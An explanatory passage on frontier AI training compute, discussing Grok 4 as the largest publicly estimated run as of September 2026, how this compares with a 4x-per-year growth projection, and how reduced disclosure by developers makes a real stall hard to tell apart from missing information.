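As of September 2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI released the model in July 2025. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have reached 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so the simple projection was still roughly accurate after five years. By September 2026 it would have reached about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times the largest known run.

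Transformer reported that some people put Grok 4's training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Grok 4 was barely larger than Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the known record had hardly moved since February 2025. The record also stalled after AlphaGo Zero, but that system's developers had published enough detail for outsiders to estimate its compute and see that nobody had passed it. For 2026, it is much harder to tell a real stall from a lack of information.

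In 2025 Epoch AI noted that leading developers were publishing fewer details about training. Even in 2023 it had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models. Eight models on its list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models on the list came out in May 2025. Training compute is especially hard to estimate for reasoning models, because they also use extra compute when answering questions, which makes their benchmark scores a poor guide to how much was used in training.

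Epoch AI's *AI scaling* showed more than 3,700 models in its database by 24 November 2026, up from about 3,000 in September 2025. But a new entry helps establish the distribution of training compute only if someone can estimate how much compute the model used, and this is often hardest for the most important closed models.

Companies could have trained something larger. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. Epoch AI had also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest run with a public estimate that month. A few companies may have moved well ahead of everyone else again, or the largest runs may have stopped growing for a while, and the known figures fit both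 possibilities.
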